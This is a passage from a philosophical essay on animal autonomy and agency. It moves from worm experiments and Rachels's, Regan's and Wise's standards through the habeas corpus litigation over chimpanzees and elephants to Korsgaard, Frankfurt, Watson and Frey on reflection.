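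In 1913, Hermann Jordan watched worms outdoors at night by the light of an oil lamp. None crawled all the way out of its burrow, which counted against Hanel's theory. A worm would stretch out, sweep its front end about, seize the first thing it touched and pull. If the leaf jammed across the hole, the worm either gave up or tried another spot, and sometimes happened to grip the leaf near the tip. Otto Mangold confirmed this in 1925 and showed that chemistry matters as well. He removed the smell from bundles of pine needles, then coated one half of each bundle with powdered leaf and the other half with powdered stalk. The worms drew in only one of about twenty bundles by the stalk half.

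Jordan's observations are hard, though perhaps not impossible, to reconcile with Darwin's clean triangles. Darwin looked for creases at the base, but a worm that first tugged at the middle would have left them further up.

Korb and Salewski (2010), in *Unearthening Old Data*, applied modern statistical tests to Darwin's counts and found that the preference for the tip outdoors was far too strong to be due to chance. They wrote that they could not reject his conclusion that worms seem to act intelligently. This supports Darwin less than it seems to, because the tests only compare the counts with chance, and a worm that regrips until the leaf moves could produce the same counts as one that judges shapes. Brown, Feller and colleagues (2003), in *With Darwin, earthworms turn intelligent and become human friends*, thought that Darwin had exaggerated and that instinct predominated. They also pointed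 out that acting much as a man would act proves nothing by itself. Their verdict on Darwin's claim is the better one, although "instinct" is a rather crude word for a worm changing its grip on a jammed leaf.

The triangle trials don't test whether worms meet Rachels's standard, because nothing in them made the worms' usual strategy fail. Worms take most leaves by the tip, and they took the paper by the tip too. Jordan's worms came closer to meeting the standard, because they tried something else after a failure. Darwin thought that an animal that tried different methods would come near to intelligence, and he was surprised at the thought that a worm might do this.

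Regripping probably does not amount to devising a strategy. George Romanes, a younger naturalist who studied animal minds, suggested giving one worm repeated lessons with paper triangles to see whether it took the tip more and more often. That would have been a good test, but in 1926 Rudolf Malek did something simpler and held leaves so firmly that no grip could succeed. His worms pulled three or four times at one spot and ten or twelve times at others, then ignored the leaf, although they would start again if he offered it an inch away. They were persistent and stopped for a while when pulling failed, but they showed little sign of having a new idea.

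### Ten changes in a garden

Suppose we test three things in the same garden. The first is a small wheeled machine that rolls to the gate and pushes it gently. The second is a machine that does the same but also has four stored fallback moves, which it tries in order: the gap in the hedge, a plank leaning on the wall, a flap in the side door, and a harder push at the gate. The third is the dog. In each case the goal, or what we treat as the goal, is to reach the lane. We make ten changes, one at a time, each of which stops the usual gentle push from opening the gate.

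| Change | Rigid machine | Machine with list | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gate latched, gap open | fails | gap | gap |
| 2. Gap wired up as well, plank in place | fails | plank | plank |
| 3. Plank gone too, flap unlocked | fails | flap | flap |
| 4. Gate jammed with mud, no other way out | fails | harder push | fails |
| 5. Wheelbarrow in front of the gate, gap open | fails | gap | gap |
| 6. Gate bolted, gap full of thorns, flap unlocked | fails | flap | flap |
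| 7. All known exits shut, soft soil under the fence | fails | fails | digs |
| 8. All known exits shut, a box beside the wall | fails | fails | climbs |
| 9. All known exits shut, owner in the kitchen | fails | fails | barks until she comes |
| 10. All known exits shut, a latch worked by a string | fails | fails | fails |
| **Score** | **0** | **6** | **8** |

The scores separate the rigid machine from the other two and make luck an unlikely explanation of the dog's performance. If blind thrashing freed an animal three times in ten on average, and the trials were independent, it would score eight or more only about once in 630 tests. The dog's two failures matter little because, although it had no idea what to do about the string, it had already found its way out in eight other situations.

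The gap between six and eight is much less informative than it looks. The machine with the list succeeded in all six situations its builder had foreseen and in none of the other four. The dog succeeded in five of those six and in three of the other four. If we had stopped after the sixth change, the machine would have scored higher, six to five.

Its builder could also go home, add four more moves to the list, and bring the machine back the next day to score ten out of ten. It would then beat the dog, although the builder would have done all the devising. To find out whether the machine can devise anything, we would have to set ten new changes after the builder had finished the list. If its score fell to one or two while the dog's stayed at seven or eight, we would have good evidence of a difference. The evidence would still not be conclusive, since a sufficiently enormous list, a sort of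 giant look-up table, might happen to cover the new changes as well. (Researchers have tried to make tests of this kind precise by putting them in mathematical form.)

The scores also don't show whether anything wanted to reach the lane. If it had been raining on the morning of the fourth change, the dog might have scratched the muddy gate once and gone back to its basket. We would record a failure, although the dog had just stopped wanting to go out. A dog that sat whining at a shut gate for ten mornings in a row would score zero, the same as the rigid machine, but nobody who heard it would doubt that it wanted something.

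### How Rachels's standard differs from Regan's

Preference autonomy depends on how an individual's desires and beliefs are related, not on what it does if its action fails. Rachels's standard also starts with a want, but most of it describes a pattern in how the individual acts on several occasions.

A man with severe dementia wants a cup of tea. He opens the cupboard beside the sink, because that is where he kept the tea in a house he left years ago. He finds plates, shuts the door, and a minute later opens the same cupboard again. He has preference autonomy, since he wants the tea and acts on a false belief about where it is. But he does not find a new way of getting what he wants. If he is equally stuck with everything else he tries to do, he lacks adaptive rationality altogether. He is still an agent, and nobody watching him would say that opening the cupboard merely happened to him.

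The route planner in a car is the opposite case. The driver sets it for Leeds. When a bridge closes it finds another road, and when that road floods it finds a third. Unlike the machine in the garden, it works these routes out from a map instead of taking them from a list, and it may produce one that no driver has ever taken. Yet it does not prefer Leeds to anywhere else and will not be disappointed if the car breaks down, so it lacks preference autonomy. Although it adapts when circumstances change, it does not want X, so strictly speaking it does not meet Rachels's standard either.

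Anything that fully meets Rachels's standard will normally have preference autonomy too, because it wants something and acts in order to get it. There may be odd exceptions, such as a worm that wants its burrow plugged and tries one grip after another with no belief about which will work. It might eventually find a new way to plug the burrow without meeting Regan's requirement of a belief. Still, adaptive rationality is generally the more demanding standard, and making it necessary for agency would exclude the man at the cupboard.

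Regan's and Rachels's views are largely compatible. Regan said what has to be true of the dog, and Rachels described behaviour that gives us reason to think it is true. Regan himself cited much the same kind of behaviour as evidence of beliefs and desires.

### Vagueness, and the want that Rachels assumed

Rachels did not say how many changes count as "a sufficient number", and it would have been a mistake to give a figure. "Tall" and "bald" have no sharp boundaries either, but we can still say that one man is balder than another. Because Rachels thought that rationality comes in degrees, he could say that a dog has more of it than a worm and less than most people, without saying where it begins. Vagueness becomes a problem when something all-or-nothing, such as a legal right, depends on whether an animal counts as rational. Somebody then has to draw a line, as legislatures do with the voting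 age, and it will be partly arbitrary.

A more troubling problem is that the result depends so much on which changes we choose. If the animal's ancestors often met such changes, it may have evolved the right responses. If the changes are too remote from its way of life, it will fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to reason, as a dog may fail to pull a string because it has paws. Darwin handled this problem well by using paper triangles, which were new to worms but easy for them to feel and drag about. Rachels's standard works best with changes of that kind, which are unfamiliar to the species but within reach of the animal's body and senses. The standard is still vague, but with this restriction its vagueness no longer lets the experimenter decide the result in advance.

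Another objection is that Rachels's sequence begins with an individual that wants X, which assumes what most needs showing. Everything after that could be true of the route planner. One reply, which Regan used for dogs, is that we credit a neighbour with wants on much the same evidence. But the route planner behaves this way too, so if behaviour is our only evidence, the same reasoning would credit it with wants.

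Rachels could define wanting as whatever produces this pattern. Then he would no longer be assuming anything, but he would have to say that the planner wants to get to Leeds. He would do better to look for evidence of wanting elsewhere, as Regan did with his evolutionary argument. This works well for the dog, but it means that adaptive rationality cannot settle by itself whether something is an agent. It shows how flexibly an individual pursues what it wants, once we have some other reason to think that it wants anything.

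Darwin's work on worms shows how easily we can attribute a want to an animal while describing its behaviour. Worms in the warm room drew in only 44 per cent of their triangles by the tip, which Korb and Salewski found was not significantly different from chance. They also drew in 16 of 42 pairs of pine needles by the points, whereas worms in pots outdoors drew in all 72 of theirs by the base. Darwin thought the warm worms did not care about plugging their burrows properly because they had no cold air to keep out. He may have been right, since we would expect an animal that wanted a plug to take more trouble over it when it needed one more. But we would get the same figures if cold or dry air simply strengthened a reflex, so we cannot tell from Darwin's counts which explanation is correct.

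## Wise's realistic autonomy and its reception in court

While Regan and Rachels wanted to change how people think about animals, Wise wanted judges to free particular animals, so he looked for a kind of autonomy that American courts already protected. The leading opinion in the Supreme Court's 1992 abortion ruling, for instance, described choices about one's own body as "central to personal dignity and autonomy". Wise noted that state courts appealed to dignity even more often, and that many did so to protect the bodies of patients who could not decide for themselves. Any autonomy those patients had was plainly not the kind Kant described.

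### Too idealized for human beings

Wise thought Kantian autonomy was too idealized a condition for dignity because some humans never have it, many have it only in part, and nobody has it all the time. Kantians can answer the last point, but partial autonomy is a harder problem for them. A nine-year-old boy may understand why he shouldn't copy a friend's homework but be unable to say whether he should tell his aunt the truth about her cooking. A judge who counts him as autonomous has accepted less than the full capacity and must then say how much is enough. The hardest cases are people born with profound mental disabilities. They will never examine a reason in Kant's sense, but no court would let a hospital experiment on them.

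Wise also complained that nobody can verify full Kantian autonomy. Judges presume that every human being has it, regardless of ability, much as earlier generations presumed an immortal soul. This objection doesn't apply to Kantians who treat autonomy as an observable ability, but they still have to account for people who lack it. Wise named Frey and the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Carl Wellman as holding that rights belong only to those who can exercise choice and control. Wellman himself called the conclusion monstrous, and Wise said Western courts had unanimously rejected it.

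Wise's lower standard of autonomy accounts for the rights of more human beings than Kant's does, but not of all of them. A patient in a persistent vegetative state has no preferences and draws no inferences, yet she keeps her right to bodily integrity. Wise explained this by saying that judges use a legal fiction and treat such people as if they had the autonomy they lack.

### Cherniak's minimal rationality

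Wise took the core of his alternative from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, whose *Minimal Rationality* appeared in the mid-1980s. Cherniak was asking how rational something must be before it makes sense to credit it with any beliefs or desires, and was not writing about animals' rights.

If agency required perfect rationality, no human being would be an agent. A perfectly rational agent would draw every sound inference that its beliefs support, and there is no end to these. Anyone who believes that it is raining, for example, can infer that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and can go on adding alternatives for ever. Even checking one's beliefs for consistency, which is more useful, soon becomes unmanageable. Each belief may be true or false, so a person with *n* logically independent beliefs has 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ for 138 beliefs. Cherniak calculated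 that a computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in twenty billion years. Shortcuts help with many sets of beliefs, but most people have far more than 138.

Agency also requires a minimum of rationality. Suppose the dog wanted to be in the lane and believed that the hedge had a gap in it, but this never affected where it went. We would have no reason to say that it believed anything about the hedge. Cherniak therefore required an agent to make "some, but not necessarily all" of the sound inferences that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. A man who knows that the chemist shuts at five on Saturdays, and knows that it is Saturday, may still set out at half past five. We don't conclude that he has no beliefs, because he draws thousands of other inferences. Much the same is true of the dog that finds the gap but never works out the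 string on the latch.

"Some" is as vague as Rachels's "a sufficient number", but Wise's use of the idea has a bigger problem. Cherniak showed that perfect rationality is too much to require of an agent, but it does not follow that a being which meets his minimum has dignity or a right to be released from a cage. Wise added that step himself, arguing that judges already protect humans who meet only that minimum.

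### Four accounts joined by "or"

In the footnote that quotes Regan and Rachels, Wise added a passage from William Wright's "Treating Animals as Ends" (1993). Wright began with Kant's notion of a rational nature and kept only the negative part, the ability to make choices that one's desires don't determine. Such a being acts voluntarily, on intentions that an observer could state as rules, but it need not be able to evaluate its choices. A dog that goes by the hedge whenever the gate is shut might qualify.

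Wright's standard differs from Regan's more than the footnote suggests. Regan's individual acts because of its desires, but Wright requires that it be able to act without being ruled by them. The dog clearly meets Regan's standard. If it sees a squirrel and stays where it is because its owner has told it to, it may be choosing in Wright's sense, or it may fear a scolding more than it wants the squirrel. The footnote also quotes Wellman and John Rawls, who set low standards for moral agency and for a sense of justice, but the dog probably fails even those. The footnote is better read as a list of standards lower than Kant's, rather than as a single definition.

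Ten years later, in *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals* (2008), Wise combined the four main ideas in one summary. A normal human being is autonomous, he wrote, if she has preferences and can act to satisfy them, can cope with changed circumstances, can make choices even if she evaluates them badly, or has beliefs and desires and can draw appropriate inferences from them. This standard is very generous because any one of these abilities is enough. Read literally, it would make a car's route planner autonomous. Wise's summary also does Rachels a disservice by leaving out the want with which his sequence began.

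Wise claimed that most philosophers and nearly every common-law judge accept this standard. He overstated the agreement among philosophers, many of whom also require reflection. He may have been right about judges, but only in cases involving humans.

### What practical autonomy adds

Wise's own version, which he called practical autonomy, is stricter. A being has it if it can desire something, can intentionally try to get it, and has enough of a sense of self to understand, "even dimly", that it is the one who wants it and is trying to get it. He took these abilities to imply consciousness and sentience. He believed that any being with practical autonomy is entitled to legal personhood and basic liberties.

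Wise takes desiring and trying directly from Regan but adds a sense of self, which neither Regan's definition nor Rachels's standard requires. He also drops Rachels's requirement of new strategies, so the man with dementia who keeps opening the wrong cupboard has practical autonomy provided he knows that he is the one who wants the tea.

Wise probably added the condition because he held that persons, unlike things, determine themselves, and it is odd to call a being self-determining if it has no sense of itself. How many animals the condition excludes depends on the word "dimly". A dog that hesitates at a narrow gap and then squeezes through must keep some track of its own size and position. If that is enough, almost any animal that moves around to get what it wants will pass, and Wise has added little to Regan. If the animal must think of its wants as its own, the condition is strict and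 very hard to test. The Swaddle's *A Zoo Elephant Named 'Happy' Is Not a Legal Person* recalls that in 2005 Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, looked in a mirror and repeatedly touched a white X on her forehead. This is good evidence that she recognised her own body, but weaker evidence that she understands a wish to be somewhere else as her own.

### Chimpanzees, elephants and the word "person"

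In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which Wise founded, began seeking habeas corpus for chimpanzees. In this procedure, a court makes a jailer justify holding somebody. In replies to his critics printed in Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes*, Wise explained that a person in law is any entity capable of having a legal right, which is why companies and, in some countries, rivers can be persons. He said the project had never argued that autonomy was necessary for personhood, only that it was enough for a right to bodily liberty.

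American judges who have rejected this argument have nearly always held that the animal's autonomy doesn't entitle it to the writ, rather than finding that the animal isn't autonomous.

The pattern began with Tommy, a chimpanzee kept in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, New York. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026) describes how the project submitted affidavits from leading primatologists about chimpanzees' autonomy and did not allege that anyone had broken the cruelty laws. The project objected to the detention itself, not the state of the cage. In 2014 an appeals court in Albany ruled against Tommy on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. The court did not dispute that chimpanzees are autonomous, but it required something close to moral agency.

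Babies, like chimpanzees, cannot bear legal duties. The court responded in a footnote that human beings collectively have this ability, even if some individuals lack it. This changes the test from what an individual can do to what most members of its species can do. The court did not defend this change or explain why it should credit a baby with other people's abilities but disregard a chimpanzee's own.

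Eugene Fahey sat on New York's highest court in 2018, when it declined to hear a later appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. He agreed with the outcome but wrote separately to express his unease. Now retired, he argues in his brief supporting two elephants in Hawaii that the right to liberty need not depend on the ability to bear duties. The brief cites Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*. He thinks the right should depend on a being's nature, particularly its autonomy and capacity for self-determination, which is very close to Wise's position.

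Happy's case reached the same court in 2022. The trial judge, Alison Tuitt, had called her an intelligent and autonomous being in 2020 but felt bound by precedent to dismiss the petition. The high court upheld the dismissal by five votes to two. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, though it didn't deny that elephants have impressive abilities. According to The Swaddle, it also reasoned that by asking only for a transfer to a sanctuary, the project had conceded that Happy had no right to liberty. That is a poor argument, because courts have long used habeas corpus to move children from one guardian to another, and nobody infers from this that children have no right to liberty.

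The majority had a stronger argument when it warned that a ruling for Happy would call into question the keeping of pets and the use of service animals. The dog at the gate meets Regan's definition, and its owner shut the gate. A court that based a right to liberty on preference autonomy alone would have to explain why the owner may shut it. Wise could answer that a right may have exceptions, as it does for children whose parents lock the front door at night, but judges would then have to work out the exceptions one animal at a time.

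Judges Jenny Rivera and Rowan Wilson dissented. Rivera saw Happy as an autonomous creature whom the zoo was holding in conditions that prevented her from living as one. Wilson gave a reason that does not depend on any view about autonomy. He worried for the animal, but worried even more that refusing all animals any rights "denies and denigrates the human capacity for understanding, empathy, and compassion" (quoted in Nautilus' *Attorney for the Animals, Your Honor*, 2024).

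In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously against five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The justices said the case depended on whether an elephant was a "person" under the state's habeas corpus statute, not on how highly anyone regarded elephants. They held that no animal is a person under the statute, however sophisticated its mind or social life, so on this reading further evidence of autonomy could not have helped.

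Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026) reports that a court in Los Angeles took the same view of two elephants that the city's zoo had moved to Tulsa. The project did better at first in Pennsylvania. WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group's lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo* reports that Judge Mary McGinley issued a habeas corpus order for five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo and set a date on which the zoo might have to justify keeping them. In February 2026 she dismissed the case before that hearing. The state's statute covers "any person", and after consulting the legislature's definition and two dictionaries, she concluded that the word does not extend to elephants. She called the elephants remarkable and the project's aim laudable, but thought that any change was a matter for the legislature. The appeals court adopted her opinion on 5 October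 2026. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, added only that the elephants were the zoo's chattels, which have no right to the writ, and neither judge discussed autonomy.

Michigan's courts may have come nearest to denying that chimpanzees are autonomous. In October 2025 an appeals court there ruled unanimously against chimpanzees at a zoo in the Upper Peninsula. The state's Supreme Court declined to take the case the following July, saying only that it was not persuaded to review the questions. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, and WKAR's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) reports her objection that the appeals court had misapplied social contract theory in treating the apes as property and not as autonomous beings. The New York ruling about Tommy also relied on this theory, which holds that rights belong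 to those who can take on obligations in return. To argue from it is mainly to claim that autonomy is insufficient for rights, though a court that classes an animal as property may never consider what the animal can do.

The most important case still open concerns Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. The lower courts in Hawaii held that elephants are not persons. They also held that the state's habeas statute had replaced the older common-law writ, according to Townhall's *Animal Rights Activists Ask Court to Treat Elephants Like Humans* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative site. This second ruling matters because judges may develop the common law on their own authority, as the project wants them to do. The state's Supreme Court heard argument on 9 November 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

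The justices mostly asked where the right would stop. Justice Sabrina McKenna warned of a slippery slope and said the court would need reasonable limits, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. She asked about octopuses, reptiles and insects, according to Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* (2026). Justice Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien in human captivity could seek the writ, taking his example from *The Flintstones*. Most people would want a court to hear the alien's case, which suggests that they don't really think only human beings could have the right. The example therefore supports the elephants' side, but it doesn't resolve McKenna's concern about insects.

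Most of these courts decided the petitions as a matter of law, so the zoos seldom had to answer the scientific evidence. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the defeats about whether elephants are autonomous, though they do show a good deal about what American judges take "person" to mean.

### The advantage of resembling us

In Honolulu, the project's lawyer said that the elephants' autonomy included self-awareness, empathy, an understanding of other minds, true teaching and long-term memory. This list makes elephants sound much like people, but none of these abilities is necessary for preference autonomy, and most go well beyond practical autonomy.

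In *Rebuilding the Wall* (2001), Bill Davis, a lawyer sympathetic to animals, had criticised Wise for this. He borrowed the word "intelligenceism" from the philosopher Colin McGinn for the habit of ranking animals by how closely their minds match ours. He argued that thinking and planning are merely humans' chief means of survival, as keen sight is the eagle's and going without water is the camel's, and that nobody would give camels extra rights for their endurance. He feared that Wise would knock down the wall between humans and other animals only for courts to rebuild it a couple of feet further out, with chimpanzees inside and rabbits and cows still outside. The new wall might be stronger because animals' own advocates had laid its foundations. Davis preferred the philosopher Stephen Clark's view that we should care for the weak because they are weak.

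The comparison with eagles and camels fails against the right to liberty that Wise was claiming. Liberty lets an individual act on its own choices, so it is reasonable to ask whether an animal makes choices, but its eyesight is irrelevant. Davis's objection would be much stronger against a lawyer who used autonomy to decide which animals people may hurt, because a rabbit can suffer in a laboratory whether or not it has a sense of self.

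Davis's criticism is harder to answer on the question of evidence. Wise's definition of practical autonomy does not mention human beings, but he held that we can be more confident an animal has it the more its behaviour resembles ours and the more closely it is related to us. By this method he was sure that the great apes and at least some whales and dolphins have practical autonomy, and thought that African elephants and African grey parrots probably do. This is a sensible rule for gathering evidence, and Regan's evolutionary argument for animal consciousness relied on something similar. But an octopus could want things and try to get them in ways that look nothing like ours, and it would score low by this method. The method also favours animals that scientists have studied. Wise complained that the farming industry had funded no significant research into the minds of pigs and chickens.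 He suggested that we should err on the side of caution where there is some evidence of practical autonomy and a mistake would do grave harm. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because there is no such evidence until someone studies the animal.

Wise's defence of his approach was partly strategic. He thought an argument for an animal's rights was strongest when it relied on principles judges already accepted, and he chose liberty and equality. Since he claimed only that autonomy was sufficient for rights, a victory for a chimpanzee would leave other lawyers free to argue for rabbits on other grounds. Davis doubted this would work in practice. He pointed to Thurgood Marshall, who for years won cases for Black clients under the doctrine of "separate but equal" and then abandoned it to attack segregation itself. Marshall's earlier victories did not permanently exclude anyone, whereas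 a ruling that praised chimpanzees for their intelligence might do lasting damage to cows. Nobody can yet say which of them was right. American courts have not extended these rights to animals, and the project has so far won only a few dissents.

Wise's other defence was equality, the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. In 1998 he set out three versions. An animal with full autonomy should have the same basic rights as an autonomous human. An animal with less should have rights in proportion, just as a court may let a severely disabled man move freely about an institution but not about the town. And an animal with substantial autonomy should have at least the rights that courts already give to human beings with none. This last version is the argument from marginal cases in legal form. If an infant with severe brain damage has a right to bodily integrity, a chimpanzee should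 have it too, even if it does not resemble a normal adult human.

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, found the idea of granting rights in proportion to autonomy absurd, since it would give ravens more protection than horses. He and the law professor Richard Cupp also feared that comparing chimpanzees to infants could work in reverse, and that courts might one day treat the least able human beings worse. Wise replied that this had never happened, and that men did not lose the vote when women gained it. His history is fair, but women did not win the vote by scoring well on a scale of mental ability, and a scheme that ties rights to autonomy draws attention to those at the bottom of the scale.

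The comparison with the infant creates a different problem for Wise. If she has no autonomy, then autonomy cannot be the reason she has her right, and in that respect she is just like a lobster. Wise did not want to extend the right to lobsters, and Davis quotes him as saying that it is all right to boil them because they have no brain cortex or anything equivalent. He therefore needed some other difference between the infant and the lobster. His legal fiction does not supply one, because a court could pretend that a lobster is autonomous too. Cupp and another law professor, Richard Epstein, argued that the infant differs because she is human, somebody's daughter or sister, and the law protects her as one of us. Wise thought this as arbitrary as the lines that once excluded women and slaves. If he was right, he still had to explain why the infant has rights without appealing to autonomy.

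## The case that agency requires reflection

Regan, Rachels and Wise all set standards that an individual can meet without stepping back from a desire to ask whether to act on it. The woman who wonders whether she ought to want her promotion can do this, and the dog at the gate apparently can't. Kant thought this difference decisive. As Kohler (2021) explains, he held that an agent must at least try to make itself effective and autonomous, which rules out animals. Most later philosophers who stress reflection grant that a dog acts, but they think that its desires are not its own in the way that a person's can be, or that its life is worth less because the dog cannot take charge of it.

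### Intelligence and self-government

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) distinguished actions from reactions using the example of a man who smells a pie baking. The smell may make his mouth water and may also bring him into the kitchen. Both responses have the same cause, and both are useful to someone about to eat, so neither the cause nor the usefulness can explain why only going to the kitchen is an action. Korsgaard located the difference in the man's own grasp of what he is doing, since he considers it appropriate to go to the kitchen but has no view about his mouth watering.

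Korsgaard thinks animals do something similar in a more primitive way. On her account, every action combines an incentive, which presents something as attractive or threatening, with a principle that determines what the agent does about it. A cat sees a scurrying mouse as a thing to chase. Its principle is an instinct, which it need not know it has. She uses "instinct" to cover learned responses too. A puppy that has met a porcupine sees porcupines from then on as things to avoid, and she calls an animal that can extend its responses in this way intelligent. She would count much of what Rachels called rationality as intelligence.

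Korsgaard reserves the word "rationality" for the ability to ask whether an inclination gives one a good reason to act. The puppy is aware of the porcupine and aware of it as frightening. A person is also aware that she is afraid and that her fear is inclining her to run, so she can ask whether that fear is a good reason to run. Korsgaard calls this ability normative self-government, and it makes a new kind of restraint possible. On her account, a dog holds back from chasing a squirrel only because a different response is stronger, whereas a person can refuse to act on any inclination because she judges that doing so would be wrong. Korsgaard believes that only humans can do this, though she allows that the question is empirical and that some other species might turn out to be rational too.

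According to Kohler, Korsgaard keeps Kant's two standards for action, efficacy and autonomy, but doesn't require an animal to know that it is trying to meet them. A bat that chases an insect responds to its own representation of the world, and it may succeed or fail. The principles that guide it are its own in the modest sense that they are its instincts. This is much weaker than Kantian autonomy, but Korsgaard thinks it is enough for action.

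She admits that it is hard to say exactly how action differs from reaction in an animal that has no idea of a reason. A sceptic could therefore say that the cat's legs respond to the mouse much as the man's saliva responds to the pie. This is a serious gap, although Regan left much the same one by not saying what acting "with a view to" something involves.

On this view, animals have no duties because they cannot assess the principles they act on. Kant inferred that people have no duties to animals either, since he thought only a being that helps make the moral law can bind others by it. Korsgaard replies that someone may have a claim under a law without having helped make it. Suppose only men could vote, and they passed a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. A woman could then demand that a man stop silencing her, because he accepts a law that forbids it. Whether animals have claims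 on people therefore depends on what the human lawmakers have committed themselves to protecting. When people insist that nobody may torture or hunt them, she argues, they are protecting not only their power to reason but also a creature that experiences and pursues its own good, and other animals are creatures of that kind.

Someone might answer that he means to protect only the animal nature of rational beings. Korsgaard borrows a test for this from Allan Gibbard. Suppose this person is about to permanently lose his ability to reason, and can decide now whether somebody will torture him afterwards. He is unlikely to say that it won't matter. The test is persuasive about pain, but people who think pain is bad whoever feels it could have reached the same conclusion without appealing to legislation. Her argument matters more for how it changes Kant's system, where reflection remains necessary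 for having duties but is no longer necessary for acting or for being owed anything.

### Is the dog a wanton?

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their desires. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and he called the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes. Someone who wants a particular desire to be her will has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Not every second-order desire is of this kind. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand their craving, but who has no wish to take it and may even make sure that he can't.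 Frankfurt thought that only someone with second-order volitions is a person.

Frankfurt called an agent without second-order volitions a "wanton". He illustrated the difference with two addicts who have the same physical condition and always end up taking the drug. One hates his addiction and fights it. The other has never considered whether he wants to be moved by his craving. He may be clever about getting the drug, and may have some aversion to taking it, but he does not care which desire prevails. The first addict does care, and he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. He can say this even though Frankfurt grants that the craving is literally his own desire, because he has sided with his desire not to take the drug and so made that desire more truly his. Frankfurt added a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving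 if it faded. This man could not stop if he wanted to, but Frankfurt thought he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it.

Frankfurt counted very young children and all animals that have desires as wantons. Regan's preference autonomy does not require preferences about preferences, so a dog with only this kind of autonomy is a wanton. Including all animals may be too broad, since a dog that turns its back on a biscuit it is not allowed to eat could conceivably be trying to weaken its own desire, though it is more likely avoiding an unpleasant sight.

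Calling the dog a "wanton" makes it sound more heedless than it need be. A wanton can delay acting until it has reasoned about how to get what it wants, so it could fully meet Rachels's standard. It is also an agent by Frankfurt's definition. Frankfurt and Regan could agree about everything the dog does at the gate and disagree only about whether to call it autonomous.

They might also disagree about what follows from the dog's inability to take sides. Frankfurt held that a wanton has no identity apart from its first-order desires, and so can neither win nor lose when they conflict. But one could instead conclude that all the dog's desires are its own. The unwilling addict is estranged from his craving only because he has sided against it, which the dog cannot do with any of its desires. When it goes through the hedge, it is not acting against a better or truer self that would rather have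 stayed at home.

### The regress

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about his own second-order desires. Suppose the unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving but doesn't care whether that wish has any effect. A second-order volition is itself only a desire, so after adding it to the conflict we still don't know which desire is truly the addict's own. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so would a fourth.

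Frankfurt had anticipated this. He described a man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt thought that this man's decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so he can properly refuse to consider whether he wants to want what he wants. Watson found this either arbitrary or an admission that commitment matters rather than the order of the desire. If so, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and Watson thought they usually do. They ask what is most worth doing before they ask which desires they would like to have. This seems right. The woman with the promotion may say that she is thinking about her desire, but she will probably decide by thinking about the job.

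*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the later replies to the regress into two families. Structural theories, including Frankfurt's and Michael Bratman's, look at how a person's attitudes fit together now. Procedural theories, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, look more closely at how she came to have them. The article criticises both for treating autonomy as a metaphysical fact, when in practice people claim it, dispute it and settle the dispute among themselves. This is a fair description of how adults treat one another, but it is hard to apply to a dog or a baby, who cannot take part in such disputes.

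The regress seems at first to support the view that a dog's desires can be its own. If every desire had to be approved by a higher one before it could belong to anybody, nobody would own any desires. Some attitude must therefore be a person's own without such approval, and we need a reason why it cannot be a first-order desire. Watson offered a reason by replacing Frankfurt's levels with two sources of motivation, values and appetites. A person's values are the ends and principles that she would, in a cool moment, say make for a good life. She can reject some of them, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. Watson thought we normally suppose that animals have no values and are moved only by appetite and perhaps passion.

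Charles Taylor made a related distinction in *Responsibility for Self*. He wrote that his dog evaluates a beefsteak positively, but only in the sense that it wants the steak. A man who is tempted to run away, but stays because running would be cowardly, judges one of his desires to be base. He can do this without expecting staying to bring him something he wants more. A dog that leaves the steak alone to avoid a scolding has only compared two things it cares about.

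Watson's theory still distinguishes the woman from the dog, and it avoids the endless series of higher desires. But it does not show that the dog isn't acting. Watson himself distinguished free actions from intentional ones. His example of unfree action is a kleptomaniac, who steals intentionally even though his desire to steal is independent of his values.

### Control over a life

Frey, who had earlier denied that animals have beliefs, set a stricter standard than any of these writers. He held that autonomy makes human life more valuable than other animals' lives, a view on which Gruzalski, in *Autonomy and the Orthodoxy of Human Superiority*, finds a surprisingly strong consensus among philosophers. In a 1987 paper, Frey described autonomy as control, and Comstock finds three requirements in his account.

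The first requirement is freedom from interference by other people. Frey told of an academic who feared that his wife would not be promoted and offered to write papers for her to revise and submit as her own. She was insulted, because she wanted to make something of herself. The second is control over one's own desires. A lecturer who wants a serious career may have to give up playing in a semi-professional basketball league. The third is choosing for oneself what sort of life to lead. Someone who becomes a professor only because her mother and grandmother were professors may be free and disciplined but still fail this requirement. Frey also described a successful businessman who longed to paint but kept building up his father's firm, and called him servile.

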